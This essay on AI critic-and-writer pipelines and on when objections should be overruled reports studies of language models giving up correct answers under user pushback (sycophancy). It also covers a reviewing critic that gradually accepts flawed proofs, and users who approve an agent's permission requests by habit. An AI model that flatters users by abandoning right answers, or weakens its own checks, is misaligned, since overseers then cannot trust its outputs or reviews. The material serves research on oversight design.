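The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the writer usually kept its own answer. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. The group acted on far more of its useful objections. However, it also changed correct answers after 29% of false objections, compared with 8% in the pipeline.

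Part of this difference comes from the rules, which let members of the group revise the draft themselves but allowed the pipeline's reviewer only to send it back with advice. The group also generated about 50% more text per problem, so its higher accuracy may not be due only to how it handled criticism.

In the first of two changes to the pipeline, Yang and colleagues required the writer to acknowledge each objection explicitly. The share of useful objections that changed the answer fell to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. The writer could satisfy the instruction without changing its answer, much as an agency can respond to a public comment and then approve the same project.

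They then placed the reviewer's advice directly in the text the writer was working from. Accuracy rose to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline, even though the share of useful objections that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 22.7%. This casts doubt on the idea that the pipeline did worse because the writer ignored good advice.

In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline's reviewer was again more precise, and its useful objections again changed far fewer answers (9.2%, against 74.2% in the group). But the designs ranked differently overall, so a design that acts on more criticism is not always better.

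### Giving up a right answer

The standard early experiment on whether models back down when challenged is FlipFlop, from Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2023). Ten models answered classification questions and were then challenged with a reply such as "Are you sure?", whether or not they had been right. Over 67,640 conversations, they changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. Every model lost accuracy, by amounts ranging from about one point to 35. The average loss also depended on the wording of the challenge. It was 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

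Laban and colleagues limited each reply to 200 tokens (word fragments). *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that such limits can change the result. Lee told four small open models that their answers to multiple-choice questions seemed wrong, without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B had only 96 tokens to reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

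Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the writer was right to begin with. If *a* is the share of answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the challenge corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that the writer abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

The challenge therefore helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that limit is 76%, and the model started at 66%. A writer that responded the same way but started out right 90% of the time would lose about 8 points of accuracy.

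Lee challenged every answer, but a critic can be selective. If a critic rejected 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, the writer that was right 90% of the time would gain about 2 points instead of losing 8, even though it responds to each objection in the same way. So a critic with few false rejections is most valuable when the writer is already good.

Simply challenging an answer seems to help much less on questions of fact. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied 81 questions that the small model Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both times it was asked. Asking several more times corrected two answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

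Lee's and Tran's results are compatible. Tran asked for brief answers, and a model that does not know a fact cannot work it out by thinking longer. Lee's models had more room to reason and only four options, so even a random switch away from a wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of being right.

Tran also found that a plausible wrong answer in the user's message led models to abandon many right ones. So a critic that proposes a correction probably has more influence than one that only objects, and does more damage when it is wrong. An argument for a wrong answer can also mislead the writer. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), seven models read a case for a wrong option after answering correctly. They abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%.

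Every model changed its answer more often when the prompt described the argument as the model's own earlier reasoning, by an average of 7 points. Developers who use self-review might therefore do better not to tell the writer the critique's source. Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the figures may be too high for models that reason before they reply.

All these flip rates need careful reading because, as Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the usual measure doesn't distinguish between a model correcting a mistake and a model giving in to the user. They tested eleven recent models, replaying each conversation with and without the user's pushback to subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

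On arithmetic questions, two of Anthropic's models reacted to pushback in opposite ways. When the user disagreed fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. It often responded by redoing the calculation in writing, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Under the same pressure, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. When its reply showed no working, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

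When Huang and Zhang inserted a mistaken calculation into Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply, the model was less likely to correct the result after a challenge than when the reply gave only the wrong result. A draft that shows its working can therefore make an error harder to correct, at least if the writer relies on the old reasoning instead of starting again.

### Giving up a justified objection

A critic that reviews the same work repeatedly may gradually become easier to satisfy. The clearest example comes from *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for research-level mathematics. An author and a critic, both using GPT-5.5 Pro, work on a proof over many rounds. The critic remembers earlier drafts so that its comments stay consistent, but the system replaces it with a fresh critic every three rounds. If the critic with a memory accepts a proof, a fresh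 critic must also accept it.

ProofCouncil entered FirstProof, a challenge of ten problems without public solutions, and expert referees judged six of its proofs correct with at most minor revisions. On problem 10, the critic with a memory accepted seven successive versions of the proof, but a fresh critic rejected every one. The referees also found the final version incomplete, which suggests the fresh critic was right.

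Schmitt and colleagues do not establish why the first critic gave in. It may have checked whether the author had answered its earlier objections instead of reading the whole proof again. The author's explanations may also have persuaded it.

A fresh critic still shares its model's blind spots. On problem 8, the system accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim the proof's sources did not support, and the referees rejected it for that reason. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions after being given a human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproved after being given the referees' reports.

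On problem 3 the critic made the opposite mistake. It rejected the proof at every stage, but the referees found it correct apart from minor revisions. The critic may have noticed something that needed fixing and wrongly treated it as a reason to reject the whole proof. The referees saw the proof only because ProofCouncil submitted it without the critic's approval. A rule of discarding unapproved work would have left the system with five successes instead of six.

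### Which remedies have evidence?

The evidence is strongest for outside checks. In Yang and colleagues' study, a single model with no critic could try again whenever a checker found that its answer did not match the reference answer. Its accuracy rose from 57.4% on the first submission to 78.8%, so it solved about half of the problems it had first got wrong. It also used about an eighth as much text per problem as the pipeline with a reviewer. A reliable checker never rejects a correct answer, so the writer never has to resist a false rejection.

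Developers seldom have a reference answer in ordinary use, but they may have a partial substitute, such as a test that runs the code. In ProofCouncil, the agent writing the draft could ask another agent to run computations, which in several cases found counterexamples to the draft's claims. For questions of fact, the system can search for evidence. Tran found that giving a model one retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors if the sentence contained the answer, and at most 16% if it did not. In the worst case, a sentence without the answer also turned 70% of right answers wrong.

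Using a different model as the critic is promising, but it is unclear from the evidence whether such a critic helps because it is different or because it is more capable. Tao and colleagues had models revise each other's answers, and on the mathematics questions only the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1, improved answers from most of the others. That suggests ability matters more, at least when the second model rewrites the answer. A fairer test would use several critics equally good at solving the problems, some from the same model family as the writer and some from others.

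The case for a fresh critic rests largely on problem 10. Testing it would cost little, because a developer can show the same drafts to critics with and without a memory of earlier rounds and compare both with expert judgements. The full ProofCouncil system, by contrast, cost about $350 per problem, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost $12. Of the nine problems that Schmitt and colleagues analysed, ProofCouncil solved six and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four. The extra money also paid for many drafts and for advice from other models, so the difference is not due to the critic alone.

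Giving models room to reason has better experimental support, since Lee compared short and long replies to the same questions, but the models were small and the questions multiple-choice. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference when its replies were short. Laban and colleagues had more success with training, which cut one model's loss of accuracy by 60%.

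A system can also keep the earlier draft and restore it if a revision seems worse. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) tested this with GPT-4 on its own set of 440 reasoning tasks. Accuracy was 79.8% with the feature and 77.1% without it, a difference of about 12 tasks. The system compared drafts using its own estimate of the errors in each, so it could still keep a worse revision that looked convincing. An outside test would be a better way to choose between drafts.

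## When should an objection be overruled?

When some members of a group object to what the rest want, somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. In 1962, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. Their answer, reproduced in Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, weighs two costs against each other.

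*External costs* are what a member expects to lose from decisions that others make against her wishes. They fall as the required majority grows, and reach zero under unanimity because she can refuse anything that would hurt her. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of deals lost when bargaining fails. They rise with the required majority, and steeply near unanimity. If a group needs 60 of its 100 members and one demands too much for her vote, the others can turn to someone else. If it needs all 100, each member can hold out for most of the gain, and the most stubborn members get the largest share.

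The best rule has the lowest total of the two costs. The table uses invented numbers. When the stakes are moderate, members expect to lose 40 from hostile decisions under a simple majority, 24 under a two-thirds rule, 8 under a 90% rule and nothing under unanimity. These losses are a quarter as large when the stakes are low and four times as large when the stakes are high.

| Majority required | Decision cost | Total cost, low stakes | Total cost, moderate stakes | Total cost, high stakes |
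|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10 | 20 | 50 | 170 |
| 67% | 20 | 26 | 44 | 116 |
| 90% | 45 | 47 | 53 | 77 |
| 100% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A simple majority is best when the stakes are low, two thirds when they are moderate and 90% when they are high. Buchanan and Tullock therefore saw nothing special about 51%, and thought a group should use different rules for different kinds of decision. They expected people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property. One example is a town that lets an owner put land to a new use only if nearly all the neighbours agree.

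Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* acknowledges that letting one person decide for everyone would minimize decision costs, but that person could impose costs on the others. A group can also reduce these external costs without requiring a larger majority. If the people who use a new road pay for it, those who voted against it lose less, so a smaller majority is enough.

The argument assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. It works poorly in a society with a permanent majority and a permanent minority, because each group can predict which rule will suit it. An AI developer doesn't have this problem, because she can set the rule for both the critic and the writer. For her, the external costs are the harm from bad work, and the decision costs are the delay and lost work caused by objections.

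### How often Congress overrides a president

Congress seldom reaches the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Congressional Research Service (2019) counts 2,576 vetoes between 1789 and July 2019, of which Congress overrode 111, or 4.3%.

That percentage understates how often Congress overrides a veto when it has a real chance to. Of the vetoes, 1,066 were *pocket vetoes*, in which the president leaves a bill unsigned after Congress has adjourned, and Congress cannot override those. It overrode 7.4% of the other 1,510. Most vetoes before 1961 were of private bills, which benefit a named person or company, and Congress rarely fought for them. From 1961 to January 2026, it overrode 39 of 268 regular vetoes, or about 15%.

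The override rate also varies widely between presidents. Congress overrode 15 of Andrew Johnson's 21 regular vetoes, but only nine of Franklin Roosevelt's 372. Johnson's opponents held more than two thirds of the seats in Congress, so the difference is probably due more to the number of opponents than to the quality of the vetoes.

A low override rate doesn't show that the objections were good. Neither chamber has to vote on a vetoed bill, and leaders often skip the vote when they expect to lose it. Even a bill that passed with unanimous support can fail an override vote. In December 2025 Donald Trump vetoed two bills, one to help pay for a water pipeline in Colorado and the other to add land in the Everglades to a Native American reservation. According to Reuters' *Republican-led House fails to override Trump vetoes*, both had passed Congress unanimously. The House tried to override both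 vetoes in January 2026 and fell short of two thirds each time.

AP's *House refuses to override Trump veto of clean water project in Colorado* reported that only 35 Republicans voted to override the pipeline veto and 24 the reservation veto. Trump had objected that the pipeline would cost federal taxpayers too much, and the Speaker of the House called his reasons "very reasonable". Some members may have found them persuasive. But the White House had raised no objection before the bills passed, and the pipeline bill's sponsor, a Republican, said some colleagues did not want to go against the president.

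In the Polish Sejm, when a deputy from a minor district objected, the others sometimes acted as though they had not heard him, possibly because of his low rank. Whoever rules on an objection should have no reason to fear or flatter the person who made it, or the ruling will depend on who objected.

### A rule for one objection

Suppose an overseer has a piece of work and an objection to it. Let *q* be the chance that the work is right despite the objection, *B* the gain from going ahead if it is right, and *H* the harm from going ahead if it is wrong. Blocking the work is worth zero. Going ahead is worth, on average,

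*qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*

This is above zero when

*q* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is a quarter of the gain, the overseer should overrule the objection when the work is more than 20% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 50% if harm and gain are equal, 80% if the harm is four times the gain, and 95% if it is 19 times the gain.

Under this rule, it is sometimes right to release work that is probably wrong, though many people would find that reckless. A programmer who tries a doubtful fix on a spare copy of a program loses a few minutes if it fails and may save a day if it works. But the rule only makes sense if *B* includes everything that would be lost by blocking. For Cape Wind, that was the whole project, because the developer lost its power contracts during the delay.

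Tanveer's olympiad experiment gives measured values of *q*, because every problem had a reference answer. The writer's own model objected to 59 answers, of which 18 (31%) were right. The other capable critic, gpt-oss-20b, objected to 28, of which one (4%) was right. If a wrong answer does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 20%, so an overseer should overrule the objections from the writer's own model and uphold those from gpt-oss-20b. Releasing the 59 answers that the writer's own model objected to would be worth 7.75*B* (18*B* minus 41 × 0.25*B*). Releasing the 28 that gpt-oss-20b objected to would lose 5.75*B*.

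If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for overruling an objection rises to 50%, and both critics' objections should stand. The self-reviewer's objections should be overruled only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 44% of the gain from a right one.

These percentages are rough because there were so few objections. The true figure could plausibly be from 19% to 44% for self-review, and as high as 18% for gpt-oss-20b. At a threshold of 20%, listening to gpt-oss-20b therefore looks fairly safe, while overruling the self-reviewer is less certain than it seems.

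An objection's value also depends on how good the writer is. Tanveer's writer was right 52% of the time. Suppose a better writer is right 90% of the time and the critics' error rates stay the same. Then 78% of the answers that self-review rejects would be right, as would about 24% of those that gpt-oss-20b rejects. Because 24% is above the 20% threshold, an overseer should start overruling gpt-oss-20b, even though its objections were nearly always right with the weaker writer. A developer who upgrades the writer without changing the critic should therefore measure *q* again.

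### Revision as a third choice

The overseer can also ask for a revision and release the result. After one revision, 24 of the 59 answers that self-review had rejected were right (nine that the writer repaired and 15 that it left unchanged), as were 13 of the 28 that gpt-oss-20b had rejected. The table gives the total value of each choice, in units of *B*.

| Choice | Self-review, harm a quarter of gain | Self-review, harm equal to gain | gpt-oss-20b, harm a quarter of gain | gpt-oss-20b, harm equal to gain |
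|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the original | 7.75 | −23 | −5.75 | −26 |
| Revise, then release | 15.25 | −11 | 9.25 | −2 |
| Discard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the harm is small, revising the work is the best choice after an objection from either critic. If the harm equals the gain, discarding the work is best, though only by a narrow margin when the objection comes from gpt-oss-20b.

These figures ignore the effort of revising. At the lower level of harm, revising after self-review gains a total of 7.5*B* over releasing the originals. That is about 13% of *B* for each of the 59 revisions, so a revision is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is worth less than that. After an objection from gpt-oss-20b, the next best choice is to discard the work, and a revision is worth up to 33% of *B*.

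The overseer can do better still by checking whether the writer changes its answer after self-review. The writer left 24 answers unchanged, and 15 of those (63%) were right. It changed 35 answers, and only nine of those (26%) ended up right. So if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the overseer should release the unchanged answers and discard the changed ones. This gains 6*B*, whereas releasing everything loses 11*B*.

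After objections from gpt-oss-20b, the pattern reversed. The writer stood by four answers, one of which was right, and changed 24, of which 12 became right. Four cases are too few to rely on, but the reversal makes sense, because a writer who insists is more likely to be right when the critic often objects to good work. An overseer who has not measured the critic's error rates cannot tell whether the writer is right to insist.

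### How overruling becomes a habit

Under this rule, an overseer who knows only a critic's average record has to treat every objection the same way. For Tanveer's self-reviewer at the 20% threshold, that means overruling all 59. Accuracy would then be 52%, the same as without a critic, and the developer would still have paid for 100 reviews. Applying the rule to one objection at a time can therefore justify rubber-stamping everything. That is a reason to look for a way to tell the 18 groundless objections from the other 41, or to get rid of the critic.

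Checking an objection takes time and may not be worthwhile. Suppose an AI critic gives a programmer 50 warnings, each of which takes a minute to check. Only one is justified, and finding it saves 30 minutes of repair work. Checking a warning therefore saves 0.6 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes, so the programmer sensibly ignores them all and misses the real fault. If the critic's developer removes 25 of the false warnings, the average saving rises to 1.2 minutes and checking becomes worthwhile. The critic then prevents more harm with fewer warnings, because the programmer checks them and finds the fault. But if the change also loses one in five of the justified warnings, the average saving falls to 0.96 minutes, and the programmer will again ignore them all.

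Hospitals call this problem *alert fatigue*. Prescribing software warns doctors when a new drug may be dangerous because of a patient's allergy or another drug the patient takes. In a 2006 review of earlier studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. A high override rate may be harmless, since many alerts concern risks that the doctor has already considered. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Karen Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode about half the alerts, and reviewers judged only about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, which shows that the clinicians were not separating good alerts from bad ones very well.

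Hospitals have tried showing doctors fewer alerts. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of dangerous drug combinations. One interrupted the doctor for every combination, while the other sorted them by severity and did not interrupt for the mildest. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them and 10% at the other. Other differences between the two hospitals could explain part of the gap, but we would expect such a gap if doctors pay more attention to alerts that are more often worth reading.

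Making an alert harder to override can also be dangerous. In a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, software made it almost impossible for doctors to order the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% of similar cases in the control group. The trial ended early because the alert, which was close to a veto, wrongly delayed treatment that four patients needed.

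An AI agent that asks its user for permission before each command puts that user in the doctor's position. If nearly every request is harmless, approving all of them is tempting and usually right. A developer can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether the user is still reading the requests. They could check by occasionally inserting a request that nobody should approve, in a setting where approving it does no damage.

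### Rules for settling a dispute

Overseers rarely know *q*, *B* and *H* exactly, so organisations rely on simpler rules. Each rule reduces one kind of failure but risks another.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it risks | Evidence from AI pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection must carry evidence that someone can check | Vague or invented objections | Dismissing a real fault that is hard to demonstrate | Jin and Chen tested it on short programs |
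| An objection must arrive by a deadline | Endless delay | Missing faults that take time to find | In use, but without a test of its effect |
| The dispute ends after a fixed number of rounds | Endless revision | Stopping just before a repair, or releasing bad work | In use, with one small comparison of stopping rules |
| A third judge who did not write the draft decides | Either side winning by default | Extra cost, and errors that the judge shares with the critic | Schmitt and colleagues used one after acceptances only |
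| Irreversible acts need a higher chance of being right | Disasters that nobody can undo | Blocking urgent work | Proposed |
| Someone audits a sample of past rulings | Overruling out of habit | Extra cost, and learning only after the harm is done | Proposed |

#### Evidence that someone can check

Jin and Chen built a filter that automatically overrides a critic's rejection of a program when running both the program and the critic's proposed fix gives no support for the objection. On the HumanEval tasks, the filter cut GPT-4o's false-rejection rate from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the false-acceptance rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. If correct and faulty programs are equally common, the filter saves about 26 correct programs from rejection for each extra faulty one it accepts. It is therefore worth using unless a faulty program does more than 26 times as much harm as a correct one does good. On the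 QuixBugs tasks, where the tests are often shallow, that limit for GPT-4o is only 12 times. An override is only as reliable as its checks, and these checks included the benchmarks' own tests.

Jin and Chen also suggest that prompts should distinguish possible risks from confirmed violations. A pipeline could then stop work for confirmed violations and only record possible risks. They did not test this.

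Whether the objector or the defender should have to provide the evidence depends on the kind of work. A working program can be presumed correct until someone finds an input that breaks it. But in a mathematical proof, an unjustified step is a fault even if it is true. The referees who rejected ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 over an unproved claim did not need a counterexample, and a rule requiring one would have overruled them.

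#### Deadlines and limits on rounds

A deadline matters less than what happens when it passes. An American president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither and Congress is in session, the bill becomes law. If Congress has adjourned in the meantime and he cannot return the bill, it dies. Congress cannot override this "pocket veto" and has to start again with a new bill. Pocket vetoes make up about 41% of the vetoes in the Congressional Research Service's count.

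The permitting law of 2026 sets a 150-day limit on lawsuits, after which silence counts in the project's favour. This suits cases where most objections are weak and delay is expensive. A developer whose AI critic fails to reply in time must also decide whether to treat silence as approval. Tanveer's pipeline accepted work when the review was unreadable. That is reasonable for practice problems, but the override formula would justify it for a system that moves money only if unreviewed work was already right often enough to pass the higher threshold.

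ProofCouncil, the author-and-critic system for research mathematics, stops when its critics accept a proof, it reaches a maximum number of rounds, or it runs out of money or time. During development, Schmitt and colleagues raised the maximum from 10 rounds to 200, so in practice a 24-hour limit ended most disputes. According to GPT-5.5 Pro's analysis of the logs, the system solved some problems only after several rounds of criticism, but on others it kept patching the same gap without getting closer to a proof. The higher maximum allowed some successes that a low one would have prevented, along with a lot of futile patching.

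A limit based on progress might work better than a fixed number. The overseer could end the dispute when two successive revisions fail to resolve the same objection, then start a new attempt with a different approach. Schmitt and colleagues suggest running several attempts side by side for this reason, although they warn that it would cost much more. They didn't test this or compare different limits on the same problems.

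#### A third judge

ProofCouncil has a fresh critic confirm its acceptances, which adds another veto. This critic stopped the incomplete proof on problem 10, but nothing in the system could overrule the mistaken rejections on problem 3, and replacing the critic every three rounds did not help with that problem. If developers also want to catch false rejections, a judge should review work that a critic keeps rejecting and be able to release it.

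Escalating objections to such a judge works best when the critic is unreliable and the judge is reliable. Suppose she passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, independently of the critic, and harm is again a quarter of gain. If she ruled on the 59 original answers that Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected, the answers she released would be worth about 13*B*, compared with 7.75*B* if every objection were overruled. If she ruled on the 28 that gpt-oss-20b rejected, she would release about eight wrong answers and, at best, one right one, for a loss of about 1*B*, so it would be better to let those objections stand.

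If the answers go to her after revision, she adds value in both cases, because many more of them are right by then. But the gain is small, about 6% of *B* for each answer that self-review rejected and 5% for each that gpt-oss-20b rejected. A person's time could easily cost more than that. As with repeated review, a judge who makes the same mistakes as the critic adds less.

Reviewers can also miss a mistake when they all start from the same description of the task. Before the challenge, Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from mathematicians and heard back about 21 of them. No mathematician reported that a claimed solution was mathematically false, but two said that the system had solved an easier problem than the one they meant. The author and the critic had read the question the same way. The person who asked the question is the best judge of such a dispute, and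 the software behind ProofCouncil can pause a run to let a person answer. Schmitt and colleagues did not measure how much this would help.

#### Acts that nobody can undo

Buchanan and Tullock wanted a larger majority for decisions that could do severe damage. Under the override formula, overruling a single objection likewise requires more confidence when the possible damage is greater. Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to a company's website that is worth 10 if it works. If a bad change does 2 in harm because somebody can restore the old page the next morning, the agent should go ahead when it is at least 17% likely to be right. If a bad change would delete customer records and do 200 in harm, the agent should be at least 95% likely to be right.

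Backing up the records makes the change easier to undo, and that may be simpler than making the critic more accurate. An overseer can also let the agent prepare the change on a copy while the objection is open, and hold back only the irreversible step.

But refusing to act can also have irreversible effects. The patients in the warfarin trial could not recover the time they spent waiting for treatment. A rule that always blocks when in doubt is cautious only if waiting does little harm. This applies most to an AI agent responding to an emergency, such as an attack on a computer network, where an hour's delay might do more damage than a mistaken response.

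#### Auditing past rulings

An overseer can find out whether she overrules objections too often by having an independent expert check a random sample of the work she released over an objection. Suppose the stakes are such that she should release this work only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. If only 60 pieces in a sample of 100 turn out to be right, she is overruling far too readily. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 10 percentage points either way, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. The audit is most useful if it breaks the results down by type of objection, since she may be right to dismiss complaints about style but not those about security.

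The expert should also examine some of the work she blocked. Otherwise the audit will uncover every harmful override but none of the good work she blocked, and its findings will keep making her stricter. Blocked work is harder to judge because nobody has seen how it would have turned out. In mathematics, a referee can read a rejected proof as easily as an accepted one, which is how the false rejection on problem 3 came to light. But for a blocked railway or an untried medicine, the expert would have to estimate the result, and other experts would probably disagree with her estimate.
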